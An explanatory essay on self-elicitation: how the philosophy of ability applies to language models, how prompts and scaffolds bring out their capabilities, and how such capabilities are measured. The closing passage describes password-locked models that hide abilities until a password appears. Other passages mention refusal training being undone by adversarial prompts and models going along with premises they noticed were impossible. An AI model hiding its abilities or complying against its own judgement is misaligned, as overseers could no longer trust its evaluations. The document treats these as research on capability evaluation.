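# Self-elicitation: whether language models can bring out their own capabilities

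## Prompts, elicitation and what it means to say that a model can do something

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Whether it succeeds at a task depends a good deal on the text that comes before its answer. People who test or use models therefore put much effort into finding the wording, worked steps or tools that help a model do well, which researchers call elicitation. In self-elicitation, the model itself produces the reasoning, plan or tools it needs, without a hint from anyone about how to succeed. Experiments can settle how far models are able to do this only once it is clear what it means to have a capability, which is partly a philosophical question.

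### A question about a car wash

In February 2026, a one-line puzzle spread on social media: someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, so should they walk or drive? They should drive, since the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised the distance to 100 metres and gave the puzzle to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Asked plainly, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials. Adding the statement that it was an expert adviser left the score at 0 of 20. When Jo then added an instruction to work through four headings (situation, task, action, result), the score rose to 17 of 20.

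The instruction contained no facts about cars. When Jo replaced the method with facts, such as the car's make and that it was in the driveway, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials. Jo attributes the difference to the second heading. In all 17 successes, the model had written a task statement about the car, such as "get your car to the car wash", while in the three failures it had written one about the person. This pilot study tested one question on one model, and zero successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, but the difference between 0 and 17 successes is very unlikely to be due to chance.

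Whether Sonnet 4.5 could solve the puzzle before Jo added the instruction depends on what "can" means. It failed all twenty times, which suggests that it could not. But it can also be said to have been able to solve the puzzle all along, because the added lines contained no information about car washes and changed nothing inside the model.

### The basic vocabulary

A language model is built around a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a score to each token in a fixed vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The program adds that token to the list and runs the function again. The prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to write.

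Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model wrote itself. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, can therefore change the answer. A scaffold is the program around a model that calls it repeatedly and gives it tools and memory. An agent is a model run in a scaffold that lets it act over many steps.

An eliciting condition is whatever must be in place for a model to perform a task reliably, such as a prompt, written reasoning, tools or a scaffold. Elicitation means putting that condition in place without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. In the car wash case, the eliciting condition seems to have been a written statement of the task with the car as its main subject. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that statement, but only after Jo asked for one.

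### Competence and performance

The view that Sonnet 4.5 could solve the puzzle all along draws on an old distinction in linguistics and cognitive science between competence and performance. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate it with a man called Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but his competence, which lies in his head, is the same as before. A failure of performance therefore does not entail a lack of competence.

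Machine-learning researchers make a similar point. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through training. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single failed test item is not enough to diagnose the problem, because ambiguous wording or an accident of sampling may have caused the failure.

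Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, apply the distinction to puzzles of this type. They gave twelve models 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise and hide it among numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to continue in 54.8% of cases. The researchers deliberately kept requests that models get wrong, so this figure does not estimate how often people encounter such failures. They then took cases from four models in which the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and repeated the requests without the misleading framing. More than 90% of the new responses were correct. They conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence".

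That conclusion goes further than the retest supports. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models, noticed the problem and went along with it in 13.2% of the benchmark. In a further 41.1% it never raised the problem. The retest left out these cases, which are the ones where the model might really lack the knowledge. More generally, if every failure can be blamed on bad conditions, then no failure counts against a capability, and the claim that a model has one becomes empty. An account of capability must therefore give some way of telling when success, as well as failure, is misleading.

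### The conditional analysis

Philosophers have long worked on the same problem for people. The best-known proposal, the conditional analysis, holds that someone can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds a strong suggestion of this view in David Hume, who in 1748 described liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to the determinations of the will. The analysis fits ordinary cases well. For example, a person at rest is able to stand up because she would do so if she tried, while a person in chains is unable to because she would fail if she tried.

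It also has well-known troubles. A good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and did not succeed, so the conditional seems false of her, yet she surely had the ability. A defender can reply that she has a general ability to sink such putts, which one miss does not disprove, and lacked only the specific ability on that occasion. For a language model the general ability is usually the one of interest, and this is why definitions of model capability ask for reliable success over many inputs. (A different objection, that someone might succeed if she tried and yet be unable to try, needs separate treatment.)

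### Harding and Sharadin's version for models

A simple way to apply this to models would be to drop the requirement of trying and say that a model can do something if there are some background conditions (the prompt, the way of picking tokens and the rest of the set-up) in which it reliably does it. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners already understand capability this way, but they reject the definition because reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose Kevin has memorised which vases are forgeries, or sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. He would get a perfect score without being able to detect forgeries.

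They restore the conditional to deal with this. Their conditional analysis of model abilities, or CAMA, can be put as follows, with M for the model, φ for the task, B for a set of background conditions and q for a particular question or item:

A model M can φ if and only if there is some B in which, reliably across q, M succeeds at φ-ing if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at φ-ing.

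Harding and Sharadin replace the notion of trying with being "directed at φ-ing". They still use the word "try" as shorthand, but make no claim about will or intention. Their behavioural test for it is that the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter.

Their example is a model that answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If the output is directed at adding, it should change when 24 replaces 23 but stay the same when "What is the sum of" replaces "What is". The model could also answer 57 without adding, in either of two ways. If the prompt begins with the instruction "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer will still be 57 when 24 replaces 23, so the first part of the test fails. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen to answer 57, but that answer will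 probably change when the question is reworded, so the second part fails.

An evaluator who follows CAMA runs many items under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. The more outputs the evaluator discards, the weaker the evidence, because a model that hardly ever tries can easily satisfy the condition that it succeeds when it tries.

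In about 70% of the failures in Jo's car wash trials, the model treated the question as one about distance, to which walking is a good answer. On CAMA, one could say that those outputs were not attempts to get the car washed, and so would not count against the ability. Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to sort prompting methods. Worked examples in a prompt help to make a model try the intended task rather than another, whereas a chain of thought raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. The four headings may well have both effects.

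### Testing for trying in practice

A correct "drive" does not by itself show that the model took the car into account. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses what is in effect the first part of Harding and Sharadin's test. It pairs each question with a near-identical one in which the hidden requirement no longer holds. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, walking is fine, and a model that still answers "drive" has merely been favouring the cautious option. The paper's selectivity score is S = p_A − p_R, where p_A is the probability of the cautious choice when the requirement applies and p_R is its probability when it does not. A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, even if it answers the original question correctly.

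On 100 such pairs, which human raters had checked, ten models made the cautious choice in 12–39% of trials where nothing called for it, compared with about 10% for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 got every original question right and still had a p_R of 0.18. The models did better on the second part of the test, where adding an irrelevant clause, such as the colour of a couch's cover, barely changed their answers.

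One case in the study shows how coarse a test on outputs can be. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, favours driving to the car wash at every distance and walking to a coffee shop ten metres away, so it passes the behavioural test. But Li and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind the answers. The model's preference for walking to the car wash falls with distance along the same curve as its preference for walking to the coffee shop, but starts lower. If the need for the car alone determined the answer, distance would make no difference. Harding and Sharadin allow that behaviour underdetermines the best explanation of an output, and that deciding between explanations may require looking inside the model.

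The implications for Jo's result are mixed. Nobody tested the four headings on a version of the puzzle in which the car could stay at home, so some of the 17 successes might reflect a general push towards driving. Li and colleagues tried three prompts about method on four other models, and only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount. That prompt asked the model to break the goal into steps or resources, and the gain was 0.04. However, the task statements that the model wrote under Jo's four headings had the car as their main subject in all 17 successes and centred on the person in all three failures. This makes it more likely than not that the instruction brought out some grasp of the problem, though a paired test would be better evidence.

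### Who brings the conditions about

CAMA requires that there be some background conditions in which the model succeeds when it tries, but it does not specify where those conditions come from. A prompt that took an expert a month to find satisfies the definition as well as a line the model would have written anyway. This is appropriate for deciding whether a competence exists, but it leaves open whether the model would ever exercise that competence if left to itself.

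A second experiment shows how much the rest of the prompt can matter. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the ten-line prompt with the four headings gave 100 correct answers out of 100 on the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same headings inside a 60-line prompt from a commercial interview coach gave 0 correct answers out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to commit to an answer before it has reasoned. Under CAMA, the good result with the short prompt is enough to show that the model has the general ability, and the bad results show only that it lacks the ability in that product.

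Some measurements come close to separating what a model does alone from what it does with help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines natural capability as the probability of success on a task when the tester supplies none of its prerequisites, and intrinsic capability as the probability when the tester supplies them correctly. The gap between the two indicates how much outside help adds. But a model may have a high natural score either because it needs no preparation or because it first works out the prerequisites for itself.

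The second way is self-elicitation. To define it one needs a fixed point of departure, the starting input, which consists of the task statement and the default settings and holds no hint about how to succeed. Self-elicitation occurs when a model's own outputs, produced from the starting input, put the eliciting condition in place. Had Sonnet 4.5 answered the plain question by first writing that the task was to get the car to the car wash, and then recommended driving, it would have elicited the answer from itself. (Whether a scaffold that somebody else built may count as part of the default settings is a harder matter.)

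A self-reached capability is one that the model exercises reliably from the starting input, whether or not the model has to elicit it first. A prompt-dependent capability is one that the model exercises reliably only when someone else supplies the eliciting condition. Both definitions need a threshold for "reliably". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a lower bound on the probability of success to exclude lucky guesses, but where to set the bound is a choice, and Harding and Sharadin note that even one success may be a concern for something like hate speech. If 17 successes in 20 are enough, then solving the car wash puzzle was a prompt-dependent capability of Sonnet 4.5 in Jo's set-up. Sonnet 4.6's 100 correct answers do not show which kind of capability it has, because the follow-up did not include a test of that model without a system prompt.

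## Chisholm's condition that an agent must be able to try, applied to language models

A model with a prompt-dependent capability succeeds once somebody gives it the right start, but it seldom produces that start itself. In the 1960s, philosophers of action argued over a similar case in people, asking whether someone who would succeed if she tried, but who cannot try, is able to succeed. Their answers depended on what it takes for a step to be open to an agent. For a language model, we can measure how open a step is, because the model assigns a probability to every text it might write.

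### The red sweets

Roderick Chisholm raised the objection to the conditional analysis in 1964, and Keith Lehrer gave the best-known example of it in 1968. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lehrer imagines that someone offers him a bowl of small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace attribute this aversion to a woman called Mary.

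1. If Mary tried to take a red sweet, she would take one.
2. Because of her phobia, Mary cannot try to take one.
3. Mary can take a sweet only by trying to take it.
4. So Mary cannot take a sweet.
5. According to the conditional analysis, she can take one, since she would do so if she tried.
6. So the conditional analysis is false.

The claim that Mary would succeed if she tried is the easiest to doubt. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) are not completely convinced of it, given her phobia, but they grant it for the sake of argument. The usual defence is that, of the situations in which Mary tries, the one most like the actual situation is one where she has no phobia. A variant with a man in a coma makes this easier to accept. If he tried to take a walk, he would be conscious, and so he would walk, but nobody would say that a comatose man can take a walk.

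One could save the analysis by restricting it to non-psychological ability. In that sense Mary is able to take a sweet, because her arm works. The Encyclopedia objects that the ordinary notion of ability has psychological requirements as well as physical ones. The restriction would help even less with language models, because a model's habit of refusing certain requests and its skill at arithmetic are both in the same weights, and the model has no body to separate from its psychology.

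### Adding that she could have tried

The obvious repair is to add the missing condition, so that someone can do a thing if and only if she can try to do it and would do it if she tried. This gives the right answer about Mary, but the new condition contains the word "can", which the analysis was meant to explain. If we apply the analysis again, Mary can try if and only if she can try to try and would try if she tried to try. Her ability to try to try then needs the same analysis, and so on without end.

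In 1973 Donald Davidson concluded that the if-clause must not contain any verb for which the question "Can someone do it?" makes sense. He replaced trying with beliefs and desires. The Encyclopedia points out that this doesn't solve the case of the sweets, because Mary would take one if she desired it, but her phobia makes her unable to desire it.

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, thinks that the analysis is circular. Its defenders need a view on which trying is the action itself, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds, rather than a separate mental event that comes before the action. Asking whether Mary can try is then the same as asking whether she can act, which was the original question. An analysis in terms of choosing could avoid this circularity, but it would have to treat choice as a special kind of act and give a different account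 of the ability to choose.

Chisholm tried to state the extra condition without using "can". In 1967 he proposed that there must be no sufficient cause of the person's not undertaking the action. Kittle's counterexample is a woman called Kasumi, who lives in a universe where chance affects what people think. At 1 pm there is a 0.01% chance that someone will ring her at 1.05 to say she has won a car in a prize draw she doesn't know she entered. If she tried to confirm her details at 1.06, she would secure the prize, and nothing guarantees in advance that she won't try. So Chisholm's condition implies that at 1 pm it is already in her power to claim the car at 1.06, even if the phone never rings. Kittle thinks this is plainly false, and a tiny chance that someone will try does not seem enough to make her able to try.

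### Some other action that she could try

Mandelkern and his co-authors keep the conditional but allow what the agent tries to do to differ from what she achieves. On their act conditional analysis, someone can do a thing if and only if there is some practically available action such that she would do the thing if she tried to do that action. David, for example, cannot breathe normally by trying to, because concentrating on his breathing would disturb it, but he would breathe normally if he tried to work on a paper. Likewise, the good golfer who missed an easy shot was able to make it if, say, aiming further to the right would have compensated for a gust of wind.

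Elicitation has the same structure. In Jo's car wash trials, writing a sentence about the car seems to have been the action that led to success.

The analysis then depends on which actions are practically available. As a rough rule, Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as available if the agent could reasonably conclude in favour of it, given the goal. This normally requires her to know that the action is a way of reaching the goal. In a case they take from Timothy Williamson, Lizzie faces 100 buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize. She may press only one and doesn't know which one wins. She can press any button, including the winning one, yet it sounds wrong to say that she can win. It sounds worse if she is in a falling plane where one button turns on the autopilot and the other 99 ignite the fuel. If she told the crew "I can turn it on", they would be right to hold it against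 her. But in the prize case, a bystander who knows that the seventh button wins can truly say that Lizzie can win and just has to push that button.

Mandelkern and colleagues explain the two judgements by describing Lizzie's situation in two ways, one limited to what she knows and the other containing all the relevant facts. In seminar notes (2024, *Week 3*), Mandelkern gets the same result by dividing up her options in two ways. If the options are to press button 1, press button 2 and so on, one of them is certain to succeed. If the options are to win or not to win, trying to win will most likely fail.

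A language model is often in Lizzie's position. It could write any of the texts that would help it, but nothing in the starting input indicates which texts those are. A tester who has found a good prompt is like the bystander, and can truly say that the model is able to do the task and only has to begin in a certain way. Calling a capability prompt-dependent makes the same kind of claim. A capability is self-reached only if the model manages to do the task with the information available to it.

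### Critics of the amended analysis

On the amended analysis, Mary cannot take a sweet because she could not reasonably decide to take one. Kittle replies that someone with a phobia she doesn't know about could weigh up the matter and decide to take a sweet, but be unable to try when the moment came. The analysis would still count her as able. Kearl and Wallace describe a similar case in which a well-meaning therapist has misled the patient about her condition. They think the problem is general, because what people can reasonably decide to do often differs from what they can do. For instance, thinking hard about a throw can stop a baseball player from making it.

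A defender could require outright that the agent be able to try the action. Mandelkern does this in the seminar notes, where by default the available actions include only those the person can try to do. This handles the misled patient but reintroduces the unexplained "can". Kittle argues that the extra condition either fails to capture what it is to be able to try, in which case cases like Mary's will return, or captures it and makes the conditional redundant. Since trying is acting, a condition that captured the ability to try would already be a complete account of ability.

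Kearl and Wallace raise a related objection, that conditional analyses take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, such as raising an arm, which a person does without having to do anything else. They accept this assumption in a theory of what the word "can" means, but not in a theory of what ability consists in, because basic actions are among the main things the latter should explain.

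The charge of circularity has limited force against Mandelkern and colleagues, who acknowledge that their account may be circular and say that they aim at "elucidation, not reductive analysis". The phobic who doesn't know of her phobia is a more serious problem for them, because their rough rule seems to give the wrong answer in her case. They could reply that the rule was only a heuristic, but then availability would still need to be explained.

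### What is available to a language model

Harding and Sharadin meet the objection in a hypothetical case. Developers commonly use human ratings to train models to refuse requests for such things as hate speech. As Harding and Sharadin see it, this training mostly leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to try, which is why an adversarial prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. But suppose that the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt of any kind ever led the model to make an attempt. It would then be natural to say that the training had removed the ability. CAMA, their conditional analysis, has difficulty in agreeing, because it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. (They are not sure that this conditional has a definite truth value, given how little they mean by "trying".)

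The perfectly trained model is Mary's counterpart. Harding and Sharadin reply that CAMA can adopt the amendment of Mandelkern and colleagues if it needs to, and they suggest what practical availability might be for a model that only produces text. Given an input and background conditions, an action is available to the degree that the model is likely to perform it. This likelihood is the total probability of all the output texts that would count as performing the action. If no text would count, the action is not available at all. For the perfectly trained model, the texts that amount to an attempt at hate speech have a total probability of about zero, so the model is unable to produce hate speech by this measure.

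The definition works for the phobic who doesn't know of her phobia, because it doesn't depend on what the agent concludes. A model may be very likely to write "I will check each step" and very unlikely to check any. On this definition, announcing the check is available to the model but checking is not. The definition also stops the regress, because the weights, the input and the method of picking tokens fix the probability of a text, and a tester can estimate that probability without asking whether the model can do something further.

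For someone who wants to know what a model will do without help, the probability that it will act is what matters. Kearl and Wallace might answer that this changes the subject, because a probability of acting is not yet an ability to act, and as metaphysics that may be right. But using the probability doesn't require deciding whether a language model can "reasonably conclude" anything, and it also applies to things that may not be agents at all. Mandelkern concedes in the notes that the amended analysis has no extra resources for such things.

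### The probability of success with and without help

Let x be the starting input and let z be whatever text the model writes before its answer, which may be nothing. Each run contains exactly one such text, so the rules of probability give:

P(success | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(success | x, z)

The model's chance of succeeding alone is the sum, over every text z it might write first, of P(z | x) times P(success | x, z). P(z | x) is the chance that the model writes z, and it measures how available z is. P(success | x, z) is the chance that the model would succeed if it began with z, so it corresponds to the conditional.

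The figure to compare this with is the best that a human could achieve by supplying a text h:

max_h P(success | x, h)

A capability is self-reached if the sum is above the chosen reliability threshold, and prompt-dependent if only the maximum is. CAMA requires only that the model succeed when it tries under some set of conditions, so it depends on something close to the maximum.

The texts that count as h must be restricted, because a prompt that contained the answer would push the maximum to nearly 1 for almost any task. Harding and Sharadin exclude such prompts because, they argue, a model that merely repeats information from its prompt is not trying to do the task. Even with this restriction, no one can search every possible text, so the best prompt testers have found gives only a lower bound on the maximum. A capability may therefore seem absent because nobody has yet found the prompt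 that brings it out.

The sum is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the success rate with the best z. If a human could supply any text that the model could write, and the text worked equally well from either source, the best help would never do worse than no help. The second assumption is an empirical matter, and chat models may treat a user's words differently from their own.

Kittle's dilemma has a harmless counterpart here. P(success | x) is already how often the model succeeds alone, and one can measure it without splitting it into parts. The split is useful because it separates two reasons for a low score: the model may rarely write the text that would help, or it may fail even after writing it.

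Jo's trials with the four headings show how the parts fit together. The model wrote a task statement about the car in 85% of them and succeeded in exactly those trials, so its success rate was 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. The headings did not give the model the useful sentence; they made it likely that the model would write it. (Both factors come from the same 20 trials, so the sum is bound to come out right. It does not prove that the sentence caused the answer.)

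### A worked example

Suppose that a certain method solves a type of problem 80% of the time, and that a model which doesn't use the method succeeds 10% of the time. Left to itself, the model adopts the method in 5% of its attempts. All the texts it might write fall into two groups, those that adopt the method and those that don't, and the sum has two terms:

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135

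The model scores 13.5% alone. With the same weights, it scores 80% if a human tells it to use the method and it always complies.

Now suppose that developers train the model until it adopts the method in 90% of attempts, without becoming any better at carrying it out. Its score without help is now 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.73, or 73%. A tester who looked only at scores without help would see a rise from 13.5% to 73% and might well conclude that the model had acquired a new skill. But if the tester supplied the method both times, the score would be 80% before and after training. The training reduced the model's need for someone else to supply the method. If the threshold for reliability is 70%, the capability has changed from prompt-dependent to self-reached.

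A model can also improve its chances by making more attempts. If the untrained model makes twenty independent tries, each with a 13.5% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.865 to the power of 20, or about 5.5%, so it succeeds at least once with a probability of about 94.5%. That is better than the 80% it gets from a single try with the method supplied. However, it needs a way to check which attempts succeeded. If it picks one of its twenty answers at random, its chance of being right is still 13.5%.

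Most of the gain from repetition comes from giving a poor approach many chances, so the 94.5% is not evidence that the model usually finds the method. A model that never used the method and succeeded on 10% of tries would still have an 87.8% chance of at least one success in twenty tries. The untrained model has only about a 64% chance of using the method at least once in twenty tries. The comparison with human help is fair only if both sides get the same number of tries, because a model given the method has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries.

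The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, which is the most favourable case. At the other extreme, the model might solve 13.5% of the problems every time and never solve the rest. Its average score would be the same, but twenty tries at each problem would still solve only 13.5% of them. A tester therefore has to run each problem more than once to tell the two cases apart.

### Almost any text is possible

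One objection to defining availability by probability is that it makes everything available. The usual way of turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every text that fits within the length limit has one too, including the ideal plan for any task. If any probability above zero were enough, every model could bring out every capability that any text can bring out. Some sampling methods cut off the least likely tokens, but it would be odd if changing that setting gave a model new abilities or took them away.

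Harding and Sharadin imagine a model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. For any answer a real model gives, there is some chance that UNIFORM gives it too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10^47. Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few claims of ability are true of such a model, which is one reason they require reliability. Kasumi's unexpected car illustrates the same point for people.

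In the formula, the sum and the maximum are equal for UNIFORM because its chance of success is the same whatever text comes before its answer. Both are close to zero. A language model may score nearly as low without help but do well once somebody supplies the right text. It then has a prompt-dependent capability, which UNIFORM lacks.

The threshold should apply to the total probability of success, because any single text is almost always very improbable. Even a model that always plans well is very unlikely to write a particular 200-word plan word for word, so Harding and Sharadin add up the probabilities of all the texts that count as the same action. A tester has to choose how to group the texts, just as with dividing up Lizzie's options, and should describe each group by its content before looking at the results. If "using a good method" meant writing anything that led to a right answer,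 the model would succeed by definition whenever it used a good method, and grouping the texts this way wouldn't explain anything.

The number of attempts also matters. A model that writes the useful text once in a million attempts would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of writing it at least once. With unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, even UNIFORM would eventually solve any problem that has a written answer, but its success would be due to the search and the checker. A claim that a model reaches something alone is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts allowed and the way a successful one is identified.

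### Reluctance and inability

Another objection is that the definition does not distinguish a model that cannot find a method from one that is disinclined to use it. An honest person is unlikely to steal from a shop, but she is able to. If availability is the probability of acting, theft is hardly available to her. Similarly, the 5% in the worked example could describe a model that rarely finds the method or one that can readily use it but nearly always gives a shorter answer, and both would score 13.5%.

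Ordinary speech blurs the distinction too. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss a man, John, who turns down a dinner invitation by saying "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie". This is true in a natural sense, though he would get to the dinner if he tried. His friend Ann can truthfully reply that he is able to come if he skips the film. They explain that John's decision removes going to the dinner from the available actions and that Ann's reply restores it. That seems right about conversation, but Ann's reply doesn't change John himself. A tester wants to learn something about the model that doesn't depend on how people talk about it.

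Voudouris and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability, how hard a task a system can manage, from propensity, what it tends to do given its incentives. This suggests that researchers could tell the two models apart by changing the incentives, keeping the information about the method fixed, and checking whether the model adopts the method more often. For example, they might state in the prompt that only a correct answer counts and that length does not matter. If adoption then rises from 5% to 90%, the low figure reflected a propensity. If adoption rises only when the prompt describes the method, the model had probably failed to find it.

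The test sorts the earlier cases sensibly. John would presumably come to dinner if he had a strong enough reason, but nothing could induce the phobic, as Mandelkern and colleagues describe him, to take a red sweet. A model with ordinary refusal training resembles John, since adversarial prompts can change what it does, while Harding and Sharadin's perfectly trained model resembles the phobic. The test therefore counts reluctance as inability if no incentive can overcome it, which is what Chisholm and Lehrer thought about people and seems acceptable for models. If a different incentive would overcome the reluctance, it does not count as inability, however unlikely the agent was to act beforehand.

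In practice the test is not always conclusive, because a prompt that changes the incentives often also carries information. Telling a model that accuracy matters more than speed also hints that a slower method exists. Jo's results nearly separate the two effects. Telling Sonnet 4.5 that it was an expert adviser gave it no information about method and did not help, whereas giving it the four headings helped. This suggests that the model lacked a method rather than willingness, although a role is not quite an incentive, and some other incentive might have worked.

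When prompting doesn't settle whether a model has an ability, Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at how it responds to further training. If the model succeeds after training that takes very little computing power compared with its original training, that is some evidence that it already had the ability, and the amount of computing power needed might measure how hard the ability was to elicit. The evidence is indirect because, on their view, changing a model's weights produces a different model.

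Reluctance also affects how to read the term "self-reached capability". A model that knows a method but declines to use it lacks the self-reached capability under those incentives. This describes its behaviour accurately but could mislead as a prediction, because the model may adopt the method as soon as its incentives change, without being told how. Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting a model's propensity to try alongside its ability wherever people care about what it will do. For the model in the worked example, that would mean reporting the 13.5%, the 80%, and how much the 13.5% shifts when only the incentives change.

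## Which help counts as the model's own

In self-elicitation, a model starts with the task statement and the default settings, and its own outputs supply whatever else it needs. Whether a real run counts as self-elicitation or human help can depend on which parts of the set-up belong to the model, whether added text brings out an ability or provides a new one, and whether a model is still the same model after further training.

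### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which scores possible next tokens, and treat everything else, including hidden instructions and tools, as background conditions. But they also hold that it makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffolding as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model. They regard the choice of what to count as part of the model as largely a convention.

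Suppose a developer's program sends each task to a model with the line "First write a plan", then returns the plan with the line "Now carry it out". The model succeeds with this program and fails without it. If "the model" means only the core function, the developer supplied the request for a plan, so the run is an example of human help. But if the program counts as part of the model because it never changes, only the task comes from outside, and the larger model's use of a plan is self-elicitation.

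The narrow boundary cannot exclude all outside machinery, because the core function cannot produce even a chain of thought unless a program picks tokens and feeds them back. It is more useful to distinguish machinery that lets a model act from guidance on how to do the task. The default settings can include a loop, a memory and a blank notepad, but not the instruction "First write a plan", which is a hint about how to succeed, however many evaluations include it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a program can apply a method without stating it, for example by making twenty attempts and keeping the one that passes a test.

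Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, recommend recording a system's identity, such as its architecture and version, separately from its operating context, such as its tools and token limits. They also distinguish intermediate steps the system defines from those a person dictates. This distinction is the most important one in the planning example.

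The scaffold can make a large difference to the score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 87 professional tasks in *SkillsBench*. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 43.0% of them in the Claude Code scaffold and 42.1% in the OpenHands scaffold. With expert-written instructions, it solved 61.2% in Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an experiment in which one frontier model's pass rate varied roughly fourfold depending on the scaffold.

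One could try to measure the model's own contribution by removing the scaffold. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) compares two systems that both score 80% at retrieving facts. One falls to 20% when it loses the context window that held the facts, so the scaffold was compensating for a missing ability. The other still scores 65% without its search tool, so the tool was extending an ability the system already had. This test measures how much a system depends on a scaffold, but not where the scaffold came from. A model that had built its own search tool might also do badly without it, but its success with the tool would still be its own.

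### Eliciting and teaching

A hint such as "check the units" may remind a model of something it can already do. A page explaining an unfamiliar file format gives it something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this difference in bits for fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Their measure is

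EDL = Σ_i (ℓ_i − L_test)

Here ℓ_i is the number of bits needed to encode the correct label of example i, given the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. L_test is the average number of bits per new example after training. The sum estimates how much reusable information the model took from the examples.

Eliciting a skill takes little information. A model could respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If there are eight possible responses and nothing indicates which one the user wants, an example that singles out the right one provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Teaching usually takes far more information because it has to convey the skill itself. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments in which teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information needed for a later task by a factor of about 10 to 100, because the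 later task was then a matter of eliciting.

The measure applies to training rather than prompting, but it suggests a way to classify prompts. A prompt elicits if it selects something the model can already do, and teaches if it supplies something the model lacks. This distinction only roughly matches the one between methods and facts, since describing an algorithm that is new to the model teaches it a method, and giving it a fact that it would state if asked may only serve as a reminder.

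A tester can ask the model for the content of a hint in a separate run. If the model supplies it, the hint mainly indicated what was relevant. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may have asked the question badly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called for theoretical work on separating abilities that a prompt reveals from those that a model quickly learns from the prompt. Counting the bits of information in a prompt only partly separates them.

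Many skill files do both. A skill file is a reusable document of instructions that an agent reads when a task calls for it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026), such files often come with reference material, reusable templates or programs. SkillsBench requires skill files to contain expertise and not answers, so Li and colleagues reject any that include expected outputs or task-specific file names.

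Even so, the files can come close to a full solution. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a SkillsBench task in which an agent must identify the days when certain measuring stations recorded flooding. The three skill files cover how to download the water levels, where on the web to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days in code. A model might work out that it should compare levels with thresholds, but it cannot deduce a web address it has never seen.

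On SkillsBench, expert-written files raised the pass rate by 28.8 percentage points in natural science and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to specialised procedures that are rare in training data. If they are right, much of the gain comes from teaching models new procedures, and the full gain overstates how much existing capability models fail to elicit from themselves.

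### Eliciting and retraining

Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new one because fine-tuning does not differ in kind from training a model that happens to start with the old one's weights. So if a model can succeed only after retraining, the success belongs to the new model, even if the old model wrote the training examples and started the training run.

A small amount of retraining can still reveal what a model was able to do beforehand. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers hid models' abilities by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned these locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, and the locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B. Its answers could hardly have taught them to outperform it, so most of the extra accuracy must have come from abilities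 the locked models already had.

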